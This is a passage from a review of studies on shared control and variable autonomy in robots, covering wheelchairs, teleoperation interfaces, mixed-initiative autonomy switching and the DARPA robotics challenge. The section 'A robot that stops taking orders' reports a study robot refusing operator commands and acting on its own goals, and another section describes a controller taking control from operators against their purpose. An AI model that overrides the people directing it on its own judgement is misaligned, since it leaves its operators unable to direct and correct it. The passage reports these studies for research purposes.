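Here d is the distance to the doorway, and θ is the angle, in radians, between the doorway and the direction the chair is facing. The chair helps only if the highest confidence is above 0.2. If d is in metres, the chair starts helping about 1.6 metres from a doorway it is facing directly. At 1 metre, it still helps when it is 45 degrees off, but not at 60 degrees. With a threshold of 0, the chair would always be drawn to the most likely doorway, and with a threshold of 1 it would never help. Lowering the threshold leads to more wrong guesses, while raising it leaves more drivers without help when they need it.

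Twenty-one healthy people and one experienced wheelchair user drove this chair around an office. Participants had several collisions without assistance. They drove more safely with it and, according to eye-tracking and a secondary task, needed to pay less attention to driving. The experienced user also benefited in some circumstances, such as when busy or inattentive. The software had only three doorways to choose from, all on its map, so it had few chances to choose the wrong one. Choosing correctly would be harder in a home with a dozen places to stop.

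### Fewer joystick movements, more collisions

Sharing control can reduce the number of commands without making the journey quicker or safer. Parikh, Grassi and colleagues (2005), in *Usability Study of a Control Framework for an Intelligent Wheelchair*, compared three ways of driving to a marked place. In the autonomous condition, people chose the destination and gave no further input. In the manual condition, they steered with a joystick. In the shared condition, the chair followed its own plan, and people could divert it with the joystick. The chair tried to avoid obstacles in all three conditions. The fifty participants also did a simple maths test and picked up an object on the way. Forty-three produced complete data.

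| Average time in seconds | Autonomous | Manual | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 78.1 |
| Room 2 | 71.3 | 84.6 | 94.0 |

The times are simple averages across four groups of participants. Shared driving took the longest in both rooms, although people moved the joystick only about half as often as in manual driving. Fewer movements may not justify the extra time for someone with full use of a joystick, but halving the number of commands could matter more than an extra ten seconds to someone who can send only one reliable command a second.

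Manual driving led to three collisions in total. In shared driving, about half of the participants had a collision in one of the two rooms. The chair had no side sensors, so it could hit things in its blind spot during a quick turn. A newer chair could solve that problem, but Parikh and colleagues also blame overconfidence, since they had reminded everyone about the missing sensors before each run. People who trust a chair to avoid obstacles may steer less carefully, whatever sensors it has.

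The shared condition always came last, after manual and autonomous driving in either order, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain its slow times. Tiredness may have contributed, and earlier runs without trouble may have made participants overconfident.

### Three devices and three kinds of assistance

Parikh and colleagues varied the chair's autonomy but used the same joystick whenever people steered. Ezeh and colleagues varied both the assistance and the input device, so their experiment directly tests how well the two match. Participants sat in a stationary wheelchair and drove a simulated one through a tight corridor, an open space and a narrow doorway. They used each of three devices (a joystick, a head array and sip-and-puff) with no assistance, with linear blending (the rule above) and with probabilistic shared control.

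In probabilistic shared control, the planner first works out which movements are possible without a collision. The software then chooses the one that best combines the planner's preferences with closeness to what the driver seems to want, rather than averaging the two inputs. It treats a joystick command as exact, but a turn signalled by sip-and-puff as a wide range of possible directions and one from the head array as a narrower range. It also treats a signal to go straight ahead as exact, because a looser interpretation made the chair turn when people clearly wanted to go straight.

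| Average collisions | No assistance | Linear blending | Probabilistic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head array | 8.55 | 1.33 | 2.20 |
| Sip-and-puff | 29.00 | 9.40 | 5.36 |

Both kinds of assistance significantly reduced collisions when people used the head array or sip-and-puff, but neither made a significant difference with the joystick. This is the pattern to expect if autonomy has to fit the input device, since the same extra autonomy helps more with a difficult device than with an easy one.

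The size of the effect depends on how it is measured. Linear blending prevented 19.6 collisions with sip-and-puff and 7.2 with the head array, a difference of 12.4 collisions by the earlier measure of fit. But it prevented 68 percent of collisions with sip-and-puff and 84 percent with the head array. Probabilistic control prevented 82 percent with sip-and-puff and 74 percent with the head array. The best kind of assistance may therefore depend on the device, with blending better for the head array and probabilistic control better for sip-and-puff. Participants' satisfaction followed a similar pattern. They were most satisfied with linear blending when using the head array, and rated probabilistic control as significantly more useful than no assistance when using sip-and-puff.

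That reversal needs confirmation. With sip-and-puff and linear blending, the standard deviation was 14 collisions, so an average difference of four could easily be due to chance. The collision tests also treat each device separately, so they do not compare the gains directly, as was true in the stopped-robot experiment. The averages are slightly puzzling too, because ten people with one run each cannot average 5.36 or 8.55 collisions. The number of runs behind each figure must have varied.

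The results also depend on the participants, who were all able-bodied, aged 23 to 30, and had up to ten minutes to practise each combination. They had little trouble with the joystick, so assistance could improve little, but a person with a tremor might benefit more from assistance. Three of the original 13 could not finish the course with sip-and-puff and were excluded from the analysis. An experienced sip-and-puff user would probably have fewer collisions without assistance than these beginners did, so assistance would help less.

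Assistance made up for only some of the disadvantages of the harder devices. With probabilistic control, sip-and-puff roughly matched an unassisted joystick on collisions and distance from obstacles. But no kind of assistance made either alternative device quicker than the unassisted joystick, and NASA-TLX workload did not differ significantly between kinds of assistance for any device.

### Brain signals that hold a command or switch it

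Changing the command a signal gives can matter as much as changing the input device. *Evaluation of Switch and Continuous Navigation Paradigms to Command a Brain-Controlled Wheelchair* (Fernández-Rodríguez, Velasco-Álvarez and colleagues, 2018) tested two ways of using the same brain signal to control a real wheelchair. Participants produced the signal by imagining moving their right hand. To avoid producing it, they did mental arithmetic or made chains of words in which each word began with the last syllable of the previous one.

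With continuous control, the chair moved forward while the person imagined the movement and otherwise stood still. With switch control, imagining the movement for about a second started the chair, and doing so again stopped it. In between, the person did the other mental task. The researchers expected the switch to help because people find it hard to keep imagining a movement for a long time.

Ten of 15 able-bodied volunteers could produce the signal reliably enough to drive. These ten followed a straight path with three sections where they had to advance and two where they had to stay still.

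| Average | Continuous | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Seconds to complete the advancing sections | 42.2 | 15.5 |
| Seconds stopped where the chair had to stay still | 42.5 | 24.4 |

The switch was better for advancing and continuous control was better for staying still, probably because the two methods respond differently to mistakes. Under continuous control, a lapse in concentration stops the chair, but a false signal moves it only until the signal fades. With a switch, the chair keeps moving through lapses, but after a false signal it doesn't stop until the person notices and imagines the movement for another second. The chair took five or six seconds to travel a metre, so a false start would be harmless in an empty room but could be serious at the top of a flight of stairs.

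The switch gives the chair a very small amount of autonomy, because the chair can continue the last command without further input. However, it also continues commands given by mistake. A chair that could detect stairs might let users move forward just as easily with the switch while protecting them better against false starts. The experiment did not test this, as its chair only corrected small drifts in direction.

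Fernández-Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the best method for each user depended on their abilities and preferences. Results varied far more under continuous control, with a standard deviation of 28.7 seconds in the advancing sections, compared with 3.4 seconds with the switch. Some people can evidently sustain the signal much better than others, so a designer who chose a method from the averages alone would choose wrongly for some users.

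### Coordinates, clicks and plans for a remote arm

A person can easily send information with a keyboard and mouse, but still has to decide how much to send. *Task-Level Authoring for Remote Robot Teleoperation* (Senft, Hagenow and colleagues, 2021) compared three kinds of command for a robot arm with a camera on its hand. Eighteen engineering students operated the arm over a video call with a delay of about one second. They had 15 minutes with each interface to move boxes, remove screws, inspect a drawer and wipe a surface.

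With numerical control, users typed the position and angle of the robot's hand as six numbers. With point-and-click, they selected an object in the video and then an action, such as "loosen", one at a time. The task-level interface let them draw an area on the video, choose actions for all objects of one type within it, and combine several steps into a plan. They could also set the start, end and angle of a movement by dragging handles on the picture.

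Removing the four screws took 16 commands with point-and-click, because a person had to loosen, pick up and place each one and reset the arm in between. With a task-level plan, one selection could cover all four.

| Result | Numerical | Point-and-click | Task-level plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | Lowest | Higher | Higher, with no significant difference from point-and-click |
| Workload | Highest | Lower | Lower, with no significant difference from point-and-click |
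| Total time the robot worked alone | Least | More | Most |
| Participants who preferred it | 1 | 3 | 14 |

The gap between numerical control and the others is large, but its cause is unclear because the higher-level interfaces both gave people easier commands and let the robot use its own skills for grasping and loosening. Typing six numbers is also a weak baseline, although industrial arms do offer it. An operator with a good hand controller and no delay might have done much better.

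Point-and-click and task-level plans are easier to compare because the robot had similar skills with both. With plans, it worked without interruption for about 26 seconds longer on average. Plans resemble the queued commands that the earlier maze study lacked, and this result suggests that the number of instructions a robot can hold affects neglect time separately from how well it carries them out. The longer periods did not raise the score, however. Free time had little value because participants had nothing else they needed to do, though some drank water and one messaged a friend. The tasks may also have been too easy to reveal a difference, since average workload was very low with both interfaces.

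People said they preferred plans mainly because they could queue actions and see what the robot would do. Some who used point-and-click lost track of the screws and loosened one twice or forgot one. With a written plan, operators don't have to remember this themselves, an advantage that would probably remain with a more capable robot.

The drawer task shows why the students did not write one long program. They had to find a drawer by its label, but the robot could not read, so they looked around with the camera first and then gave the robot a short plan for the drawer they had found. A program for the whole task would have needed text recognition, a loop over all the drawers and instructions for what to do at each one. By using short plans, the students could fit their commands to what the robot could recognise at each stage.

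### Instructions in ordinary language

With task-level commands, an operator can request only the actions that designers have programmed. If the robot has no command for "unscrew the lid but leave it on", the operator cannot ask for it. An operator using ordinary language can ask for any action, but the robot may misunderstand the request or be unable to carry it out.

*Towards Natural Language Environment* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how spoken control progressed from systems that accepted fixed or highly structured commands to ones that could break an abstract request into actions and use the surroundings to fill in missing details. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, have made robots better at interpreting indirect requests and holding a conversation.

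A command given as a sentence leaves out details that people expect a listener to know. For example, "Put the cup on the table" does not specify which cup, where on the table, how to hold it, or what to do if it is full. In Senft's interface, the person supplied some of these details by dragging a handle to where the robot should grip.

Pointing can also work when a spoken command would not. The software on Senft's robot could not detect the white boxes, but people could still use the robot to move them by marking their positions in the video. Saying "Move the white box" would not have worked, because the robot could not connect the words to anything in view. A language model alone would not solve this. Spoken commands suit a robot only if it can recognise the things people are likely to mention.

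When a request is unclear, the robot can ask or guess. Asking saves time if

chance of a wrong guess × time to put it right > time to answer.

Suppose that there are two cups and the robot is 70 percent sure which one the person means. Fetching the wrong one would waste 40 seconds, and answering a question takes 8. The expected loss from guessing is 0.3 × 40 = 12 seconds, so the robot should ask. If it is 90 percent sure, the loss is 4 seconds, and it should go ahead. If one cup contains someone's medicine, it should probably ask even when it is 99 percent sure. (All these figures are invented, and the rule works only if the robot's confidence is accurate.)

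People may also ignore the question. In the office game described earlier, participants responded to 27 percent of the agent's requests for instructions. At that rate, a question about the cups would prevent an expected loss of only about 3 seconds but still interrupt the person every time. For mistakes that are easy to undo, a robot could instead announce its choice and continue unless someone objects, much as Narayanan's planning robot did with its highlighted actions.

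Liu and colleagues explored such negotiations in a virtual-reality home. Participants played both people and robots, and could communicate only in natural language. The researchers used the sessions to refine design choices, including who leads the task and how much the robots decide for themselves. As in Blocks World, letting the robot lead reduces the person's burden but makes the robot's decisions harder to understand, and people may not trust decisions they don't understand.

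This method can show what people would like to say to a household robot before anyone has built one. It cannot show how well language-model robots work, because the robots were played by people, who understood the instructions. Liu and colleagues say they assume robots with human-level perception and language. For example, a person playing a robot knows that "the other one" means the other cup, while a real robot would have to remember what it had offered and recognise the alternative.

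Spoken corrections also take time. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to say "a little to the left" and the software takes another second to respond, a wheelchair moving at 1 metre per second travels 2.5 metres before the correction takes effect. Speech can convey a complicated goal in a few seconds, but for steering it is at least as slow as the four-option switch. A robot that takes spoken instructions therefore still needs a stop button, and probably a joystick or arrow keys for small adjustments.

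## Experiments in which the level of autonomy changes during the task

An operator who can either set a destination or steer with a joystick has to decide when to do each, and the better choice can change during a single search. A robot that drives itself well along a clear corridor may lose track of its position in smoke and need someone to steer it. If the radio link then slows down, or the operator has to stop and brief the rescue team, steering becomes difficult and the robot may do better alone.

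Goodrich, Olsen and colleagues (2001), in *Experiments in Adjustable Autonomy*, treat inattention as a voluntary delay, which an operator adds to her control of one robot when she turns to another. The delay between their laptop and robot was about half a second, in which a robot moving at 0.4 metres per second travels 20 centimetres. If the operator looks away for half a minute, the robot travels 12 metres. A method of control that suits an attentive operator can therefore stop working as soon as she has something else to do.

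Variable autonomy is a design in which the level of autonomy can change during the task. Some systems allow only the person or only the robot to change it. Researchers call the design mixed initiative if either can.

Goodrich and colleagues also describe two ways to end a period of automation. Under "management by exception", the robot continues until the operator stops it, which works if the operator can easily see that something is wrong. Under "management by consent", the operator agrees to a limited piece of work and the robot signals when it stops, which suits an operator who is looking elsewhere. Their paper describes a design and reports no tests with users.

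### A button for the operator

In the simplest kind of variable autonomy, the operator changes the level by pressing a button. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation Between an Operator and an AI-Based Control* (Chiou, 2017) describes a test in which people drove a robot to the far end of a simulated maze and back. They drove with a joypad, by clicking destinations on a map, or by switching between the two whenever they liked. Artificial noise disturbed the robot's laser in one area, and in another the operator had to judge whether pairs of drawings showed the same three-dimensional object.

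People finished significantly faster when they could switch autonomy levels during the task than when they used either level throughout. They could evidently recognise when to change. But the maze had one place where the robot did badly and another where the person did, so neither fixed level could work well throughout. The advantage would be smaller in a building where conditions hardly changed.

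Operators also differed in how they used the button. One switched levels 37 times, briefly taking over at places, such as sharp corners, where he thought the robot drove poorly.

### A controller that can also switch

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, added software that could press the button too. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a destination. A route planner, using a map without sensor noise or unexpected obstacles, continually calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards it.
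2. The controller subtracts the robot's actual speed from the planner's speed. The difference is the current error, eₜ.
3. To ignore brief disturbances, the controller averages the error over time: Eₜ = 0.06 × eₜ + 0.94 × Eₜ₋₁.
4. If the averaged error exceeds about 0.07 metres per second, the controller changes the level, unless the robot is reversing. A reversing robot is probably getting out of a tight spot.

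Because of limits on acceleration, the planner's speed is never more than 0.1 metres per second above the robot's current speed. A stationary robot therefore has an error of 0.1, and if the average starts at zero, it passes 0.07 on the twentieth update. A robot moving at 0.34 metres per second when the planner's speed is 0.4 has an error of 0.06 and never triggers a change. On a clear route, however, an operator who drove steadily at 0.2 would produce the same error as one who had stopped driving, so the measure cannot distinguish cautious driving from neglect.

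Each change gives full control to the robot or returns it to the operator, so the robot's share in the blending rule described earlier jumps from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. During autonomous driving, the joypad no longer steers the robot, but the operator can press the button to regain control. When the level changes, an alarm like an aircraft's engine-failure warning sounds, a synthetic voice announces the new level, and a notice appears on the screen. The controller then cannot switch again for a couple of seconds.

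The rule for switching control does not take into account whether the other party would do any better. Chiou and colleagues assume that it would, and that the operator is willing to give up or accept control. A robot with a noisy laser could hand control to an operator who is in the middle of a radio call. This did not happen in their simulated test because the robot's difficulties never overlapped with the operator's.

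They chose 0.06 and 0.07 by replaying the earlier runs and finding the values that best reproduced when operators had switched. The controller therefore imitates the operators' timing, which may not be the best. Operators who switched more often performed neither better nor worse than the others.

### Faster in simulation, perhaps through practice

Sixteen of the 24 people from the earlier experiment came back seven months later to drive the same simulated robot through the same maze. They used mixed initiative in one run, and in another only the controller could switch the level of autonomy. Chiou and colleagues compared these runs with the same people's earlier results.

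| Average in simulation | Only the operator switches | Only the controller switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 418.5 | 392.3 | 374.2 |
| Time for one set of drawings (seconds) | 40.0 | 33.2 | 34.5 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Changes of level | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

With mixed initiative, people finished about 44 seconds sooner than when only the operator could switch the level of autonomy, and they reported a lower workload. They also judged the drawings about as quickly as when they had no robot to drive. One participant said that "even if I completely neglect the robot, at least it will do something meaningful."

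The weakness is that operator-only switching always came first, so people had already driven through the maze several times before they used the controller. The researchers had also tuned the controller on runs from that maze. Under mixed initiative, the controller made only 1.3 of the 13.6 changes, which is few to account for 44 seconds. Practice at driving could explain the good results when people were unable to switch, although, as Chiou and colleagues point out, practice at switching cannot.

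The comparison between the last two columns is more reliable, because those runs were done in the same period and in a rotated order. People finished 18 seconds sooner when both they and the controller could switch the level of autonomy, but their workload was somewhat higher.

*Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2019) reports a separate experiment that measured the effect of practice. Twenty people trained for 20 to 25 minutes, until they could complete an obstacle course without a collision. Half then used operator-only switching and half used mixed initiative, for five runs each in a larger simulated arena.

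| Average time to finish (seconds) | First run | Fifth run | One expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the operator switches | 290.8 | 280.1 | 273 |
| Either switches | 291.5 | 281.6 | 272 |

Both groups improved by about 10 seconds, and the two methods never differed by more than 2 seconds. Ten people per group are too few to prove the methods equal, and the controller had less to do here because the sensor noise and the extra task each occurred only once per run. But the result makes practice a much more likely explanation for the 44-second gain, and Chiou and colleagues accept that learning explained part of it.

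They also conclude that five runs, in an experiment of about 75 minutes, were too few for people to reach their best, because an experienced member of the team was still significantly faster. His single run with each method is a rough guide to what a trained operator can do. More usefully for other researchers, people kept improving after passing a test of competence, so an experiment that always tries its new system last will tend to favour it.

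The evidence that mixed initiative freed people's attention is weaker. The mixed-initiative group averaged 6.6 correct answers on the drawings before driving and 8.5 in the fifth run, while the other group went from 9.0 to 9.4. The mixed-initiative group had more room to improve, and it finished below the other group's starting average.

### The conflict for control

Chiou and colleagues also tested their controller on a real robot, in a corridor, two offices and an open area of a university building. Twelve volunteers used the robot to visit three places in a set order. At each one they had to find a hazard sign and a stuffed animal representing a casualty, with a meerkat for a living casualty and a teddy bear for a dead one. On leaving, they sketched the objects' positions and the robot's path on a paper floor plan. A box that was not on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces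 disturbed the laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

Everyone used all three methods, in a rotated order, so practice should not favour any of them.

| Average with the real robot | Joypad only | Only the operator switches | Either switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366.3 | 327.9 | 349.5 |
| NASA-TLX workload | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Changes of level | None | 9.1 | 15.1 |

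Operator-only switching was significantly faster than the joypad alone. Mixed initiative fell between the two and did not differ significantly from either, so the advantage the controller had shown in simulation disappeared.

The researchers attribute this to a conflict for control, in which the person and the robot undo each other's changes. Some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, or needed time to get through the narrow doorway. The controller had information only about the destination, so it registered a lack of progress and switched to autonomous driving. The operator, who had not finished, switched back. Participants said they felt restricted and sometimes found the controller intrusive. Some thought it redundant because the button was easy enough to use.

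The averages fit this explanation. The controller made 3.4 changes per run, so if the operator had reversed every one, there would have been 6.8 extra changes. Mixed initiative had 6 more changes than operator-only switching. Runs in which the controller switched more often also took longer (a correlation of 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down, or people who were already slow may have triggered the controller more often.

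This conflict arose because the controller had no information about the operator's purpose, so better driving software would not remove it. Chiou and colleagues suggest predicting where the operator is heading, taking account of whether she is busy, explaining each change in autonomy, and letting either the operator or the controller refuse a change. A simpler remedy might be a second button that keeps the robot under manual control until the operator releases it. However, she could forget to release it, and the controller was meant to cover that kind of lapse.

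### A robot that stops taking orders

A person and a robot cannot keep reversing each other's changes to the level of autonomy if only one of them can change it. In *Dynamic Robot Autonomy* (2009), Schermerhorn and Scheutz let only the robot do so. Ten students imagined that they were exploring a planet with a simulated robot, which they directed by speech. They measured "rocks" by solving multiplication problems hidden in boxes around the room. Meanwhile, the robot had to find a spot with a good signal and transmit the results within four minutes. A hidden assistant typed the spoken commands, so errors in speech recognition could not affect the outcome.

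The robot chose between its goals by calculating

priority = (benefit − cost) × urgency.

Obeying orders had a constant priority of (1,800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600. The urgency of transmitting rose steadily from 0 to 0.46 over the 240 seconds, so after t seconds its priority was

(1,800 − 200) × 0.46 × t / 240 ≈ 3.07 × t.

This passes 600 after about 196 seconds, when the robot would begin transmitting without an order. By a similar calculation, it began looking for a good spot after 150 seconds. From then on it could refuse a conflicting order, giving the reason aloud. In the comparison condition, the robot only followed orders.

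| Average | Robot only follows orders | Robot can act on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions, out of 3 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Commands given | 79.9 | 54.4 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| "Acted like a member of the team", from 1 to 9 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands", from 1 to 9 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The rise in transmissions follows almost directly from programming the robot to transmit. People gave 32 percent fewer commands, but the robot could act on its own for the last 37.5 percent of each run, so they may have stopped giving commands once it took over. The improvement in correct answers was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

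The students' opinions of the robot are more informative. Nine of the ten gave orders that it refused, yet on average they did not rate it as more disobedient. They may have accepted the refusals because they knew about the deadline and had other work to do, and because the robot explained itself. It was also pursuing a goal they shared, unlike Chiou's controller when an operator wanted to read a sign.

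However, the robot's decisions were always helpful. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned another study in which the robot's independent decisions would harm the team. Time pressure could make such a robot harder to accept, since people in Narayanan's office search intervened more as time ran out.

### A robot that reports its chances

A robot can also leave the choice of autonomy level to the operator and help her make it. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022), 155 online participants tried to get a simulated robot across a grid of obstacles, debris and craters. They could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Before some of the tasks, the software simulated the automatic drive 100 times and displayed the robot's confidence on a scale from "very bad" to "very good". Some participants received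 random confidence reports instead.

The researchers measured how people divided the driving:

control proportion = (robot's moves − person's moves) / (robot's moves + person's moves).

If the robot made 24 moves and the person made 6, the result is 18/30, or 0.6. A value of −1 means the person did all the driving.

Significantly fewer missions failed when people saw an accurate report of the robot's confidence than when they saw none. People drove the robot themselves more when its confidence was low and less when it was high. But they also tended to follow random reports, so a display that helps an operator choose a level of autonomy can also mislead her when it is inaccurate. A robot may be least able to estimate its chances of success in an unfamiliar building, where the operator most needs that estimate.

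People with reports also abandoned more missions, and the scoring may have encouraged this. They started each mission with 5 points and lost 5 for a fall into a crater, 3 for giving up and 0.1 for each manual move. The grid was about 30 squares long, so driving its full length manually lost about as many points as giving up. Someone who saw a "very bad" report therefore had little reason to drive the whole way, and some of the failures that the reports prevented may have become abandoned missions instead of successes.

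The reports appeared only before the task started. Conlon and colleagues note that such a report can quickly go out of date on a longer or more complicated task. In a fire, an operator would need a new estimate when smoke reached the corridor.

### Calling in a person when the robots fail

Construction puts different demands on variable autonomy because a robot that drops a beam may be unable to continue. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly* (2006), Sellner, Heger and colleagues compared four ways of controlling a team of robots that assembled a structure: complete teleoperation, full autonomy and two versions of sliding autonomy, another name for variable autonomy. They concluded that adding a remote operator made the team more robust and efficient.

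In related experiments, the same group studied the trade-off between speed, reliability and workload. In *Results in Sliding Autonomy for Multi-robot Spatial Assembly* (Heger, Hiatt and colleagues, 2005), the robots did as much as they could alone, and an operator took over tasks that were hard to automate or had gone wrong. This combined the reliability of teleoperation with the efficiency of autonomy, but the operator's mental demand rose in direct proportion to the gain in efficiency. *Sliding Autonomy for Complex Coordinated Multi-Robot Tasks* (Heger and Singh, 2006) reports that three robots and an operator came close to the efficiency of full autonomy and the reliability of teleoperation, while the operator's workload fell.

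The two findings on workload may reflect different comparisons. An operator who steps in occasionally has more to do than one who only watches, but less than one who controls every movement.

A team can get most of the speed of autonomy and the reliability of teleoperation. Suppose, as an invented example, that teleoperation takes 20 minutes per structure and always works, while autonomous assembly takes 10 minutes but gets stuck one time in four. If an operator can fix each failure in 3 minutes, the average is 10 + 0.25 × 3 = 10.75 minutes, and every structure gets finished. If she first needs 4 minutes to find out what went wrong, the average is still only 11.75 minutes, so each request for help can take quite a long time as long as requests are rare.

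### What a handover costs

Those 4 minutes are part of the time a handover takes. In a second experiment, Sellner and colleagues compared displays by how quickly an operator could understand the situation when the robots asked for help. An operator who presses the button herself usually knows why she is taking over, so her handovers should take less time than those a controller starts.

Changing the level saves time if

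time at the present level − time at the other level > cost of handing over and back.

Suppose a robot crosses smoky ground at 0.1 metres per second on its own and at 0.3 when an operator steers it. The operator needs 8 seconds to work out what is happening before she takes over and 4 seconds to set a new destination afterwards. Taking over therefore adds 12 seconds but saves about 6.7 seconds per metre, so it is faster only if the smoke extends for more than about 1.8 metres.

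Mistaken handovers raise the standard further. If the smoke extends for 5 metres, a correct change saves about 21 seconds, while an unnecessary one wastes 12. The controller then has to be right at least 36 percent of the time just to break even. (These figures are also invented, and they leave out whatever the operator was doing when the alarm sounded.)

A fixed level is therefore better when difficult stretches are short or when the software often misreads the operator. It is also better when one level works well throughout, because the option to switch then only adds another decision. In the office game described earlier, changing the level did not improve scores significantly over keeping it fixed.

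When conditions change during a task, the tests favour letting only the operator switch the level of autonomy, using a button. This outperformed a fixed level in simulation and in teleoperation of a real robot, although both tests came from one research group and used small arenas and mostly young participants. The evidence for letting a controller switch levels when progress is slow is weaker, because the clearest gain from this method came from the experiment most vulnerable to practice effects.

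Chiou and colleagues also see a need for a controller because an operator may be unable to press the button, for example if she is injured or the link has failed. Their experiments did not test this. For a lost link, a much simpler rule might be enough, such as having the robot drive back to the last place it had a signal after ten seconds without contact. This would not require guessing what the operator was trying to do.

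## Observations of robots at work

Most people in the experiments described so far first encountered the robot that day and faced problems that the researchers had planned. Operators of working robots may have years of practice, and they also deal with slow communication links, flat batteries and water in the electronics. Observing them can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in an experiment. But a field team rarely runs a second version of its system for comparison, and the people who built the robots often judge whether a mission succeeded.

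### A rover in a distant desert

*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports observations of a science team directing a remote rover in a desert. It examines how the scientists reached "common ground" with the rover and how the rover's level of autonomy affected this. Common ground here means an accurate, shared understanding of the rover's surroundings, plans and actions.

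When the rover mainly carried out commands, the scientists often lacked context. If they asked for a photograph of a rock and received a picture of bare sand, for example, they might not know whether the rover had stopped short, the camera had pointed the wrong way, or someone had entered the wrong coordinates. Stubbs and colleagues thought the scientists could have resolved such problems if they had been able to watch the rover at work.

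When the rover made more of its own decisions, the scientists had trouble understanding the reasons for some of them. Watching the rover would have helped less with this, because they might have seen it drive past a promising rock without learning whether it had failed to detect the rock or had calculated that it had no time to stop.

The opacity that Johnson and colleagues described in Blocks World therefore has at least two forms, and a display that fixes one may not fix the other. The field study cannot show that autonomy alone changed the kind of misunderstanding, because the terrain, the scientific questions and the team's experience also change during an expedition.

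*Using a Robot Proxy to Create Common Ground in Exploration Tasks* (Stubbs, Wettergreen and Nourbakhsh, 2008) later tested a possible remedy, a software stand-in for the robot that commented on people's plans before the robot carried them out. People with the stand-in did better on an exploration task and understood more accurately what the robot could do. The stand-in should help most when a mistake takes a long time to discover. However, it deals with the user's plans, so it would not explain a decision that the robot made by itself halfway through the task.

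### A humanoid with a half-second delay

After the Fukushima nuclear disaster of 2011, the US defence research agency DARPA launched a contest to promote human-supervised robots, as Darvish, Penco and colleagues explain in *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023). The first round, the Virtual Robotics Challenge of 2013, took place in simulation. Each team operated a humanoid robot with 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser rangefinder. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris, then attach a hose to a tap and turn a valve, and finally get into a car, drive it and get out.

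Teams attempted five versions of each task, with 30 minutes for each attempt. The network delay was at least half a second. To encourage autonomy, DARPA limited how much data teams could send.

The winning team came from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and used coactive design. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), written by members of the team, explains the method through three requirements. The person and the robot must each be able to observe what matters about the other's work (observability), anticipate what the other will do (predictability) and influence what the other does (directability). The paper cites the problems in the rover study as examples of what happens when these requirements are not met.

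The designers broke each task into steps and asked who could do each step, how reliably, and whether the other party could help. They found several answers for picking up the hose.

| Step | Who could do it | What the team provided |
|---|---|---|
| Taking steps and keeping balance | The robot, because the delay was too long for the operator to help | Reliable walking software |
| Recognising the hose | The operator | A virtual hose to drag into position on the video or a 3D model |
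| Positioning the hand | Either, but neither with complete reliability | A virtual arm that the operator could drag, green for possible positions and red for impossible ones |
| Checking the grip | The operator | A view of the 3D model from any angle |

The virtual hose marked where the robot should walk and reach. If it drifted away from the real hose in the video, the operator could see that the robot's estimate of its own position was wrong and correct the error by dragging the virtual hose back. The operator made 34 such adjustments during the hose task.

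The robot's hand hid the hose while picking it up from the table, so the operator could check the grip only in the model. The operator changed the model's viewing angle an average of 34 times per attempt over the five hose attempts, and used the model rather than the live video for 87 percent of the commands given through these two views.

The team used the virtual arm for 99 percent of arm commands and moved individual joints for the other 1 percent. Without joint control, the team would have failed three of the five attempts. Removing the least-used control to simplify the interface would have been a serious mistake. Average use is a poor guide to which method of control a robot needs when something goes wrong.

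The team had first tried to automate the grasp by recording a successful sequence of movements and replaying it. This often failed because the robot could not detect whether it had gripped the hose. They then let the operator play the sequence one step at a time, with a preview of the next step, but the operator still had to abandon the whole sequence if one step was bad. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

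The operator used an average of ten of these scripts per hose attempt. Half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. In an average attempt, the operator paused the scripts nine times to check them and corrected seven actions. Eight scripts still failed, but the operator recovered from every failure. The recoveries are good evidence that the final interface was useful, although no attempt in the contest used an earlier version for comparison.

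IHMC scored 52 points out of 60. Worcester Polytechnic Institute came second with 39, MIT third with 34, and the ninth-place team scored 23. The published results list each team's falls, data use and time, but not how much of its work the team automated, so they cannot show which mix of manual and autonomous control worked best.

Differences in how often the robots fell may also explain the ranking. Teams whose robots fell less often generally scored higher, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 across the nine teams. IHMC had put a lot of effort into its walking software, which may explain part of its lead. Walking probably does not explain the whole lead, because Worcester's robot fell 12 times, the same as IHMC's, and Worcester scored 13 fewer points. The rest could have come from the interface, the operator's skill or better software for the arms.

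IHMC expected to lose marks for data use because its operator was so closely involved. It lost few, scoring 95 on the contest's scale for saving data, where the top score was 99. An operator can supervise a robot closely without using much bandwidth by sending a new position for a virtual arm instead of a stream of joint movements.

DARPA promised the winners a physical robot for the next phase of the contest. A simulated humanoid can fall 12 times and continue undamaged, but a fall could break a physical one and end the attempt. With a physical robot, an operator might do better to check every step across rubble that a simulated robot could just try to cross. Even a fair ranking of control methods in the simulator could therefore be different for physical robots.

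### One commander and a swarm

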